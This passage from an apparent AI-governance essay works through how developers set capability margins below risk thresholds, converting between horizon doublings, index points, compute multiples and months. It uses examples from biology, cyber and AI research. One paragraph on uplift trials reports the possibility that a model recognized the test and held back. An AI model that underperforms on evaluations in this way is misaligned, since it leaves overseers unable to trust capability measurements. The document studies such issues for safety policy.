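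Doublings of the horizon are probably the unit that keeps a scaffold's effect most constant. Suppose a scaffold raises the log-odds of success by 0.6 on every task. At METR's usual slope, that is one doubling for any model. On 2-hour tasks, the scaffold takes a model with a 2-hour horizon from 50% to 65%, and a model with a 10-minute horizon from 10% to 17%. In percentage points, it seems to help the stronger model twice as much.

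Compute multiples would work as well as doublings if a fixed factor always linked the two, but the multiple for a single enhancement varies enormously between tests. Fine-tuning a language model on carefully cleaned scientific papers gave a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 1,700 on MATH, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and attributed this to their straight-line extrapolation. Even so, a developer that plans for "fivefold" tools should say which test the figure comes from. By the conversion used below, a gain of 1,700x would be 6.7 doublings.

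### A model five doublings below its threshold

This case is invented, but the conversion rates are real. A developer measures a 50% horizon of 2 hours, roughly what GPT-5 had in 2025, and has set its threshold at 64 hours. The gap is log₂(64/2), or 5 doublings. The best current models have far longer horizons, but METR's task suite measures a 2-hour horizon reasonably well.

The next assessment is six months away. Better prompting has added 10 points to the model's score on the task suite, and the developer expects outside tools to provide a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

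**Growth.** On METR's newer suite, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Six months is 182.5 days, so growth is 182.5/131 = 1.39 doublings. This assumes the next model follows the trend. Opus 4.6 improved faster than the trend, gaining 1.3 doublings over Opus 4.5 in two and a half months, as Cotra notes.

**Elicitation.** *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the average success rate falls by about 7 points each time task length doubles. In METR's formula, doubling a model's horizon has the same effect as halving the length of every task, so it should raise the success rate by about 7 points. The 10-point allowance is therefore 10/7 = 1.43 doublings. Lewis's figure of 6 points per doubling would make it 1.67 doublings. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* got 7.6 points per doubling after leaving out the shortest tasks,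 which would make it 1.32 doublings.

**Enhancement.** With the average slope that Ho and colleagues found, five times the training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units of capability. Their line from capability to horizon converts this to 3.69 × 0.27 / ln 2 = 1.44 doublings of the horizon. This assumes that the tools will lengthen the horizon as much as the extra training would.

**Noise.** A factor of two is 1 doubling, counted upward in full.

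The four allowances add up to 1.39 + 1.43 + 1.44 + 1.00 = 5.26 doublings, which is more than the gap. By this calculation, the model's successor could have a horizon of about 77 hours before anyone tests it.

The elicitation step assumes that the 10 points came from the whole suite. That suite includes tasks of a few seconds that the model already passes, so a 10-point gain across it is a big improvement. If the evaluators had tested only tasks of about 2 hours, the same 10 points would have taken the model from 50% to 60%. Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a slope between 0.54 and 0.69. Dividing the 0.41 rise in log-odds by that slope gives 0.6 to 0.75 doublings. The total would fall to about 4.5, and the margin would be wide enough.

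### Slower growth and random errors

At the 207-day doubling time in Kwa and colleagues' older data, six months of growth is 0.88 doublings and the total is 4.75, so the model stays below the threshold with a quarter of a doubling to spare. The margin becomes insufficient if the doubling time is shorter than about 161 days. METR's old suite gives 165 days and its new suite gives 131, so whether the margin is sufficient depends on which version of the test the developer chooses. In January 2026 METR put growth over the previous nine months at about sixfold, or a doubling every three and a half months. At that rate the total is 5.6 and the margin is insufficient.

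The slower verdict also depends on tools helping the next model as much as they help this one. If they help the next model 17% more, that uses up the spare quarter of a doubling. An effect that small would be hard to detect in any of the experiments described above.

So far the example has included an error only for the measured horizon. The other estimates have errors too, and the square-root rule for random errors matters only once those are included. Suppose the 10 points for elicitation could be 4 points too low, which is 0.57 doublings. The compute slope could be 0.20, as in the LLaMA 2 family, which adds 0.27 doublings. Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time starts at 166 days, which adds 0.22 to the growth allowance. The table applies the same proportional error to the 131-day rate, which gives 0.34.

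| Doubling time | Three expected gains | With noise only | All errors, square-root rule | All errors added directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131 days | 4.26 | 5.26 | 5.49 | 6.45 |
| 207 days | 3.75 | 4.75 | 4.95 | 5.81 |

With fast growth, the model fails every time. With slow growth, it passes under the square-root rule but fails if the errors are added directly. The square-root rule is the better choice because the four errors come mostly from different data. But the pass is fragile, because the evaluators may well have used the same tasks to measure both the horizon and the effect of better prompting. If those two errors move together, the total is 5.36.

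The verdict also doesn't show how likely the model is to cross the threshold. If the errors are roughly normal and each figure is a 95% limit, the chance that the model reaches 64 hours within six months, with better prompting and the new tools, is about 12% at the faster rate and 2% at the slower one. A developer could reasonably care more about those percentages than about whether the total exceeds five doublings.

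The noise allowance also depends on growth. If the invented model reached 12 hours and had the same interval as Opus 4.6, which extended to 66 hours, its developer couldn't rule out that it had already passed 64 hours, even with nothing set aside for growth, elicitation or enhancement. A noise allowance of one doubling is therefore right only for the present test. The last doubling of the margin, from 32 to 64 hours, is also entirely beyond the longest tasks in METR's suite.

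### The same sum in the other units

Multiplying every figure by the same factor can't change whether the allowances fit within the gap. At 4.5 index points per doubling, the gap is 22.5 points and the allowances total 23.7, so they still exceed it by the same 5%. The answer changes only when the developer replaces a converted figure with one that researchers measured in the new unit, as anyone working in that unit would. The table uses measured figures for growth in index points and compute, and for noise in index points. Its figures in months assume 131 days per doubling.

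| | Horizon doublings | Index points | Compute multiple | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.39 | 7.0 | 3x | 6.0 |
| Elicitation | 1.43 | 6.4 | 4.9x | 6.2 |
| Enhancement | 1.44 | 6.5 | 5x | 6.2 |
| Noise | 1.00 | 2.0 | 3.1x | 4.3 |
| Total | 5.26 | 21.9 | about 230x | 22.7 |
| Gap | 5.00 | 22.5 | about 270x | 21.5 |
| Wide enough? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In index points, the growth allowance comes from Epoch's trend of 14 points a year and is slightly larger than the one from METR's doubling time. The model still passes because the noise allowance is only about 2 points on Epoch's index, compared with 4.5 points for one doubling of the horizon. With 4.5 points of noise, the total would be 24.4 and the model would fail.

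The smaller noise figure understates the uncertainty, because the developer's threshold is 64 hours and has to be converted into index points. Ho and colleagues' line missed GPT-5's measured horizon by 0.4 doublings, or 1.8 points. Combining an error of that size with the 2 points gives 2.7, which brings the total to 22.6, just over the gap. A developer that had set its threshold in index points would avoid this error, but it would have needed some other reason to think the chosen score was dangerous.

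Allowances expressed as compute multiples combine by multiplication, and whether the model passes depends on the assumed growth rate. The threefold allowance for six months of growth comes from the ninefold annual increase in Anthropic's policy illustration. Ho and colleagues' rate of frontier progress, 0.55 units of capability a year, is equivalent to a 26-fold annual increase in compute, or 5.1-fold in six months. Using 5.1 instead of 3 raises the total to nearly 390x, and the model fails.

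The compute sum is also sensitive to the slope. With the LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20, the five-doubling gap is 110x and the allowances come to about 150x, so the model fails. With the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12, the gap is 2,500x and the allowances come to about 670x, so the model passes easily. This happens because the developer fixed growth at 3x and enhancement at 5x in advance. When each doubling of compute adds less capability, those multiples move the model a shorter distance toward the threshold, while the compute needed to reach it grows. A company could therefore turn a fail into a comfortable pass by using a different family of Meta's old models for the conversion.

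At either rate, converting doublings to months doesn't change whether the gap covers the allowances, because the same doubling time applies to every entry. At 207 days per doubling, the gap lasts 34 months and the allowances take up 32.3 of them. A board shown only the 34-month figure might conclude that it had nearly three years, when less than two months are unallocated.

### Counting the same gain twice

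The elicitation allowance came to 1.43 doublings and the enhancement allowance to 1.44. It was hard to see that they were nearly equal when one was given as "10 points" and the other as "fivefold". The match is a coincidence here because the numbers are invented, but in a real margin it would be a good reason to ask whether both estimates describe the same improvement, such as a scaffold that the evaluators tried late and that customers will also use.

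The total is 3.83 doublings if the two gains are identical, because the developer should then count only one of them, and 5.26 if they don't overlap at all. An overlap of 0.26 doublings, less than a fifth of either allowance, would turn the fail at the faster growth rate into a pass. A developer that wants to release its model therefore has an incentive to find an overlap, so it should have to demonstrate it.

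The shared unit can't show whether two allowances count the same gain, because unrelated gains can be equally large and different tests can give different estimates of the same gain. The evaluators have to test the two together. Suppose the horizon rises from 2 hours to 5.4 with the best prompting, and to 8 when they add the tools. Prompting and tools are then worth 2 doublings together, not the 2.87 obtained by adding their separate allowances, and the total falls to 4.39.

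The allowances are likely to overlap. Goemans and colleagues note that developers typically try to anticipate non-model gains while eliciting a model's abilities, so the tested score may already include some of what the enhancement allowance is for. METR's work in 2024 did not distinguish between elicitation and enhancement. Growth can also overlap with enhancement. METR's trend compares finished models, so it already includes each developer's post-training improvements, and the enhancement allowance should cover only what outsiders add.

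According to Goemans and colleagues, developers are increasingly asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do at most. A developer could answer that with a single set of experiments, for example by giving a team $100,000 and six months, and use the result as one allowance for both elicitation and enhancement, so that no gain is counted twice. The experiments wouldn't cover techniques that hadn't been invented yet, so the developer would have to estimate their effect from past gains, excluding gains from techniques the team had already used.

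## What each unit assumes about capability and risk

The worked case assumed that danger begins at a horizon of 64 hours. A real developer has to justify such a number and then explain how much its model's distance below that number reduces risk. The EU Code calls for a margin appropriate to the risk, which nobody can check without some view of how risk rises with capability.

### Four shapes for the relation

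R(C) is the expected annual harm from a model with capability C. The numbers in this table are invented, with the threshold at 10 units of capability and R(10) = 100. The capability units could be index points or doublings of the time horizon. σ is again the logistic function.

| R(C) | 4 units below | 2 units below | At the threshold | 2 units above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
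| Proportional: 10 × C | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Exponential: 100 × 2^(C − 10) | 6 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| S-curve: 200 × σ(C − 10) | 4 | 24 | 100 | 176 |

If risk is a step at the threshold, a model two units below it is as safe as one four units below. The developer needs to know only the chance that its model crosses the threshold, like the 12% and 2% in the worked case. If risk is proportional to capability, a model two units below the threshold still carries 80% of the harm that the developer called unacceptable, so the margin does very little to reduce harm. With the exponential relation, each extra unit of margin halves the harm.

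The exponential curve and the S-curve are almost the same below the threshold but differ widely above it. A developer therefore can't use results from models still below the threshold to determine whether overshooting by two units would quadruple the harm or increase it by about three quarters.

The shape of the risk curve also determines how much measurement noise matters. Suppose a model scores 8 units, but its true capability is equally likely to be 6 or 10. If risk is proportional to capability, the expected harm is 80, the same as at 8. If risk is exponential, the expected harm is 53 instead of 25, because harm rises much more between 8 and 10 than it falls between 8 and 6. If risk is a step function, the expected harm is 50 instead of 0.

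The shape of the relationship between capability and harm depends on the unit used to measure capability. If harm is proportional to a model's horizon in hours, it doubles each time the horizon doubles, so it grows exponentially with the number of doublings. A developer that treats each doubling as an equal step of risk is assuming that harm grows with the logarithm of hours. The same applies to multiples of compute.

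### What a developer takes for granted with each unit

A margin in effective compute or pretraining loss assumes that a model becomes more dangerous as general training improves it. Many specialists doubt this. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found wide agreement among 166 experts that training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

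METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers well behind the leaders, lets a developer rely on the assumption and skip intensive testing while its models score low on general benchmarks and on cheap tests of dangerous skills. The exemption ends if the developer has specially trained a model on chemical or biological data, because the assumption can fail for such a model, which could be mediocre in general and still dangerous.

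Using a capability index assumes that danger rises with average skill across benchmarks. Using a time horizon assumes that danger rises with the length of the tasks an AI can complete autonomously. That is plausible for an agent breaking into a network, but a novice who asks why an experiment failed needs only one good answer, not a week of autonomous work. Developers get a margin in months by dividing a margin in another unit by the rate of progress, so that unit's assumption still applies. They also need to know the future rate of progress in the dangerous skill.

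### Thresholds about people

Many real thresholds describe how much a model helps people, rather than the model's own ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording at three companies. Anthropic's lower biological threshold is about whether a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's is about meaningful assistance to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is about uplift for actors with low to medium resources, where uplift means the extra ability people gain from using the model.

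Each of these is a difference between what a person can do with the model and without it, so it depends on the person and the alternatives as well as the model. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident about this for its lower threshold, and that on a very literal reading of the higher one, "many models already" gave significant help.

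An uplift trial can put such a threshold on a scale. METR suggests giving non-experts safe tasks that resemble the dangerous work, some with the model's help and some without. A developer could run the trial with several models and plot uplift against index score. Suppose models at 140, 150 and 160 points make people 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 times as successful, and the developer decides that doubling their success is unacceptable. The threshold would then be about 162 points.

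Under the template, a developer would publish two scores instead of one. The early-warning score is low enough that the developer can be confident a model below it is not dangerous. The hazardous-capability indicator is the best estimate of the score at the threshold. If these were 155 and 162, the 7 points between them would represent doubt about where danger begins. The four allowances all concern the model, so none of them covers that doubt.

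Existing trials don't yet give a usable line. In Anthropic's trials, participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the 2x that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 scored 152 on the company's index and Opus 4.5 scored 145. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Opus 4.6 may have recognized the test and held back. If it did, the missing uplift belongs in the elicitation allowance, and nobody knows how large it is.

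### From benchmark scores to estimated harm

Risk models try to estimate R(C). They usually multiply the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success, and then estimate how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each factor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a direct formula from capability to risk desirable, but relies on expert judgment as an intermediate step, as the nuclear industry does.

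A small pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works. It covered the step of an attack on a large company in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five hacking challenges from Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest one its AI model could solve, then discussed and revised their estimates.

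The estimate was 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the attack changed, expected harm would rise in proportion, and with the latter model it would be 1.6 to 2.6 times the baseline.

The range is wide partly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard challenges would help them a lot. The other thought the challenges are tidy, isolated puzzles and real malware development is messy, so solving them proves little. More testing on Cybench would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about how to interpret the score.

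The raw estimates also suggest that risk does not rise by the same amount with each doubling of task length. The three experts in the more worried group who answered throughout put the average chance of success at 42% for a model that could solve a 42-minute task, 39% for a 123-minute task and 58% for a 244-minute task. Their average estimate fell by 3 points over the first increase in length, which is one and a half doublings, and rose by 19 points over the second, which is one doubling. One of the three explained that the 123-minute task was more tedious than creative. Three people are far too few to fit a curve to, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates as the tasks got harder. Still, several experts said that the last two tasks were on a different level, which would fit a jump in risk.

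In a larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and expressed the risk in dollars of expected annual loss. For one model, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses, nine experts estimated how AI at each level of benchmark performance would change the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a distribution of total loss.

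Experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Estimates are therefore least certain for the strongest models, where a developer near a threshold most needs them. Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's. In the exponential row of the table above, a tenfold disagreement corresponds to 3.3 units of capability, more than a two-unit margin.

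The simulated experts supplied estimates for the other eight scenarios. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts often explained that offensive ability would increase greatly once a model got past certain narrow bottlenecks. This again suggests a step, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a language model's reasoning. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

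### Biology, cyber and AI research

General units follow the dangerous skill to very different degrees in the three fields that most policies cover.

In biology, indexes built from written tests track knowledge much better than practical success. Leading models score about 52% on a test of virology troubleshooting where experts score about 22%, and they have reached the ceiling on written questions about planning. But an attack has to succeed at every stage, including physical ones that depend on hands-on skill. If planning succeeds 90% of the time and one physical stage succeeds 2% of the time, perfect planning would raise the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while raising the physical stage to 4% would double it. An index built from written tests would capture the first improvement but probably miss the second.

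Anterola and colleagues found no single biological test that covers the whole chain, leaves room to measure stronger models, and has been independently validated, so they decline to propose a numerical threshold. They also warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening the physical barriers. A developer could therefore watch its index for years while risk hardly changed, then see risk rise quickly because of equipment that no language benchmark measures.

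Cyber evaluators can test much more of the chain by having a model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 145, 152 and 161. They completed an average of 11, 16 and 22 steps, or about 0.7 more steps for each additional index point. The fit is surprisingly good, but it is based on only three models from one company.

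Complete attacks followed a different pattern. Opus 4.5 finished none in 15 attempts, Opus 4.6 none in 10, and Mythos Preview 6 in 10. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but finished only 2 in 10, though with so few attempts the difference from Mythos Preview could be luck. If most of the damage comes from finished attacks, the general unit is a poor measure of harm even though it tracks skill well. Anterola and colleagues would set the lowest cyber threshold at the first complete attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. They need to fix the budget because success keeps rising as the model uses more tokens.

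Their estimate of the harm also depends on who can use the model, which no capability unit includes. With public access, they put the additional damage from a model like Mythos Preview at about $68 billion a year. Keeping it under $1 billion would require cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and about 73% of the total comes from routine crime such as phishing, so the dollar figure is much less reliable than the count of completed attacks. But access affects the risk whatever the exact figure is. Two developers with identical models and margins can create very different risks if one publishes the weights and the other admits only vetted customers.

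A general index fits AI research better than any other field, because Anthropic's threshold is a rate of general progress, double the normal pace for a year. OpenAI's framework describes a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, Anterola and colleagues show that the two thresholds require the same extra progress. Five times the normal pace for three months brings 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual, and double the pace for a year also adds 12 months.

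They propose the fivefold version as a minimum for the whole industry, measured on a capability index. Anthropic's index rose 16 points in the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times their baseline of 16.4 points a year, which comes from two earlier Claude models. The rise amounts to about seven months of extra progress, short of the twelve that either threshold requires.

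When a threshold is set on a rate, an error in the scores needs an allowance only if it changes the slope. If better prompting would raise every model's score by 3 points, the slope stays the same and the elicitation allowance is zero. If it would raise only Mythos Preview's score by 3 points, the pace rises from 2.7 to 3.2 times normal. A model's level on the index doesn't show how large the margin is, since a company at 160 that is speeding up may be closer to the threshold than a company at 170 that isn't.

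The index still can't identify the cause of faster progress, which might be more computing power. METR needed internal access to judge how much of the roughly doubled pace at Anthropic was due to AI. The rate also lags, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help. Anterola and colleagues accept the delay because they want a minimum that every company could agree to, but a developer setting a growth allowance needs an earlier signal.

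### Measuring closer to the consequence

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a unit for AI research that doesn't use benchmark points. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would improve something by the same amount. Agents tend to be better value at budgets below the horizon because they find the easy improvements quickly, and people are better value above it.

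METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave agents a copy of the code and spent more than $10,000 on their attempts. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran the results, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, and at the human rate $3,000 buys a gain of about 1.2%.

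The unit includes costs that a time horizon leaves out, such as experiments, which made up around 70–90% of the spending in most runs. It also matches the choice an AI company makes between paying for researchers and paying for agents. But it covers only agents working alone on problems with a clear score, so it excludes the help agents give to people and any research whose goal is still unclear.

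The dollar horizon is also a poor unit for adding allowances. METR explains the crossing curves by suggesting that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so agents in a second run mostly look for improvements already found in the first. Two allowances of $1,000 therefore may not add up to $2,000. Once agents are better value at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. METR notes that, by many definitions, this would count as automated AI research if it were true across the field. A developer could therefore never state its distance from that threshold in dollars, because no finite horizon corresponds to it.

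Measured uplift stays defined, but the result depends on what researchers measure. METR lists self-reported productivity gains of around 4x for Mythos Preview and around 2x in one of its own surveys, while Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code. Only the first two figures measure productivity, and both come with strong warnings. A good trial needs many people and a comparison group, so a developer can't repeat it for every new prompt and scaffold. Measured uplift is better suited to locating a threshold than to calculating the allowances below it.

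### One unit for each risk

Lewis would, where possible, stop looking for a general unit and argue about each risk in its own terms. For cybersecurity, the evidence would include incidents, insurance premiums, newly discovered vulnerabilities, test results and practitioners' reports. Lewis admits that all of this evidence is murky, but it is at least about cybersecurity. A doubling of unemployment would clearly be worrying, but nobody knows whether an Epoch index of 300 would be. Lewis also points out that general measures track real-world effects only loosely. As time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats.

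Risks measured in separate units can't be compared or added up. If a company is one completed attack away from its cyber threshold and 0.03x away from its biological one, nobody can say which margin is narrower or where the next safeguard should go. Anterola and colleagues want to use expected harm as a common unit, and they make some progress. California's law on advanced AI treats more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, which gives a rough way to convert between biological and cyber harm. But Anterola and colleagues have no harm estimate for biology, and the estimates for cyber can differ tenfold.

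Experts seem comfortable with more than one measure. Schuett and colleagues asked whether there should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk, and the average answer was −0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2. Nearly a third of respondents were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical. The survey dates from 2024, when developers' models were further from their thresholds, so opinions may have changed.

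The objection has less force for a capability margin, because a developer has to add its four allowances for cyber and, separately, its four for biology, but never a cyber allowance to a biological one. Each risk can therefore have its own unit, provided that all four of its allowances can be converted into that unit. The growth allowance is the difficult one to convert, because forecasts of future models are given in compute, index points or horizon doublings. A line fitted to the index scores and attack steps of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would have predicted 22.4 steps for Mythos Preview, which is almost exactly right, but it would have given a developer no reason to expect six complete attacks in ten attempts.
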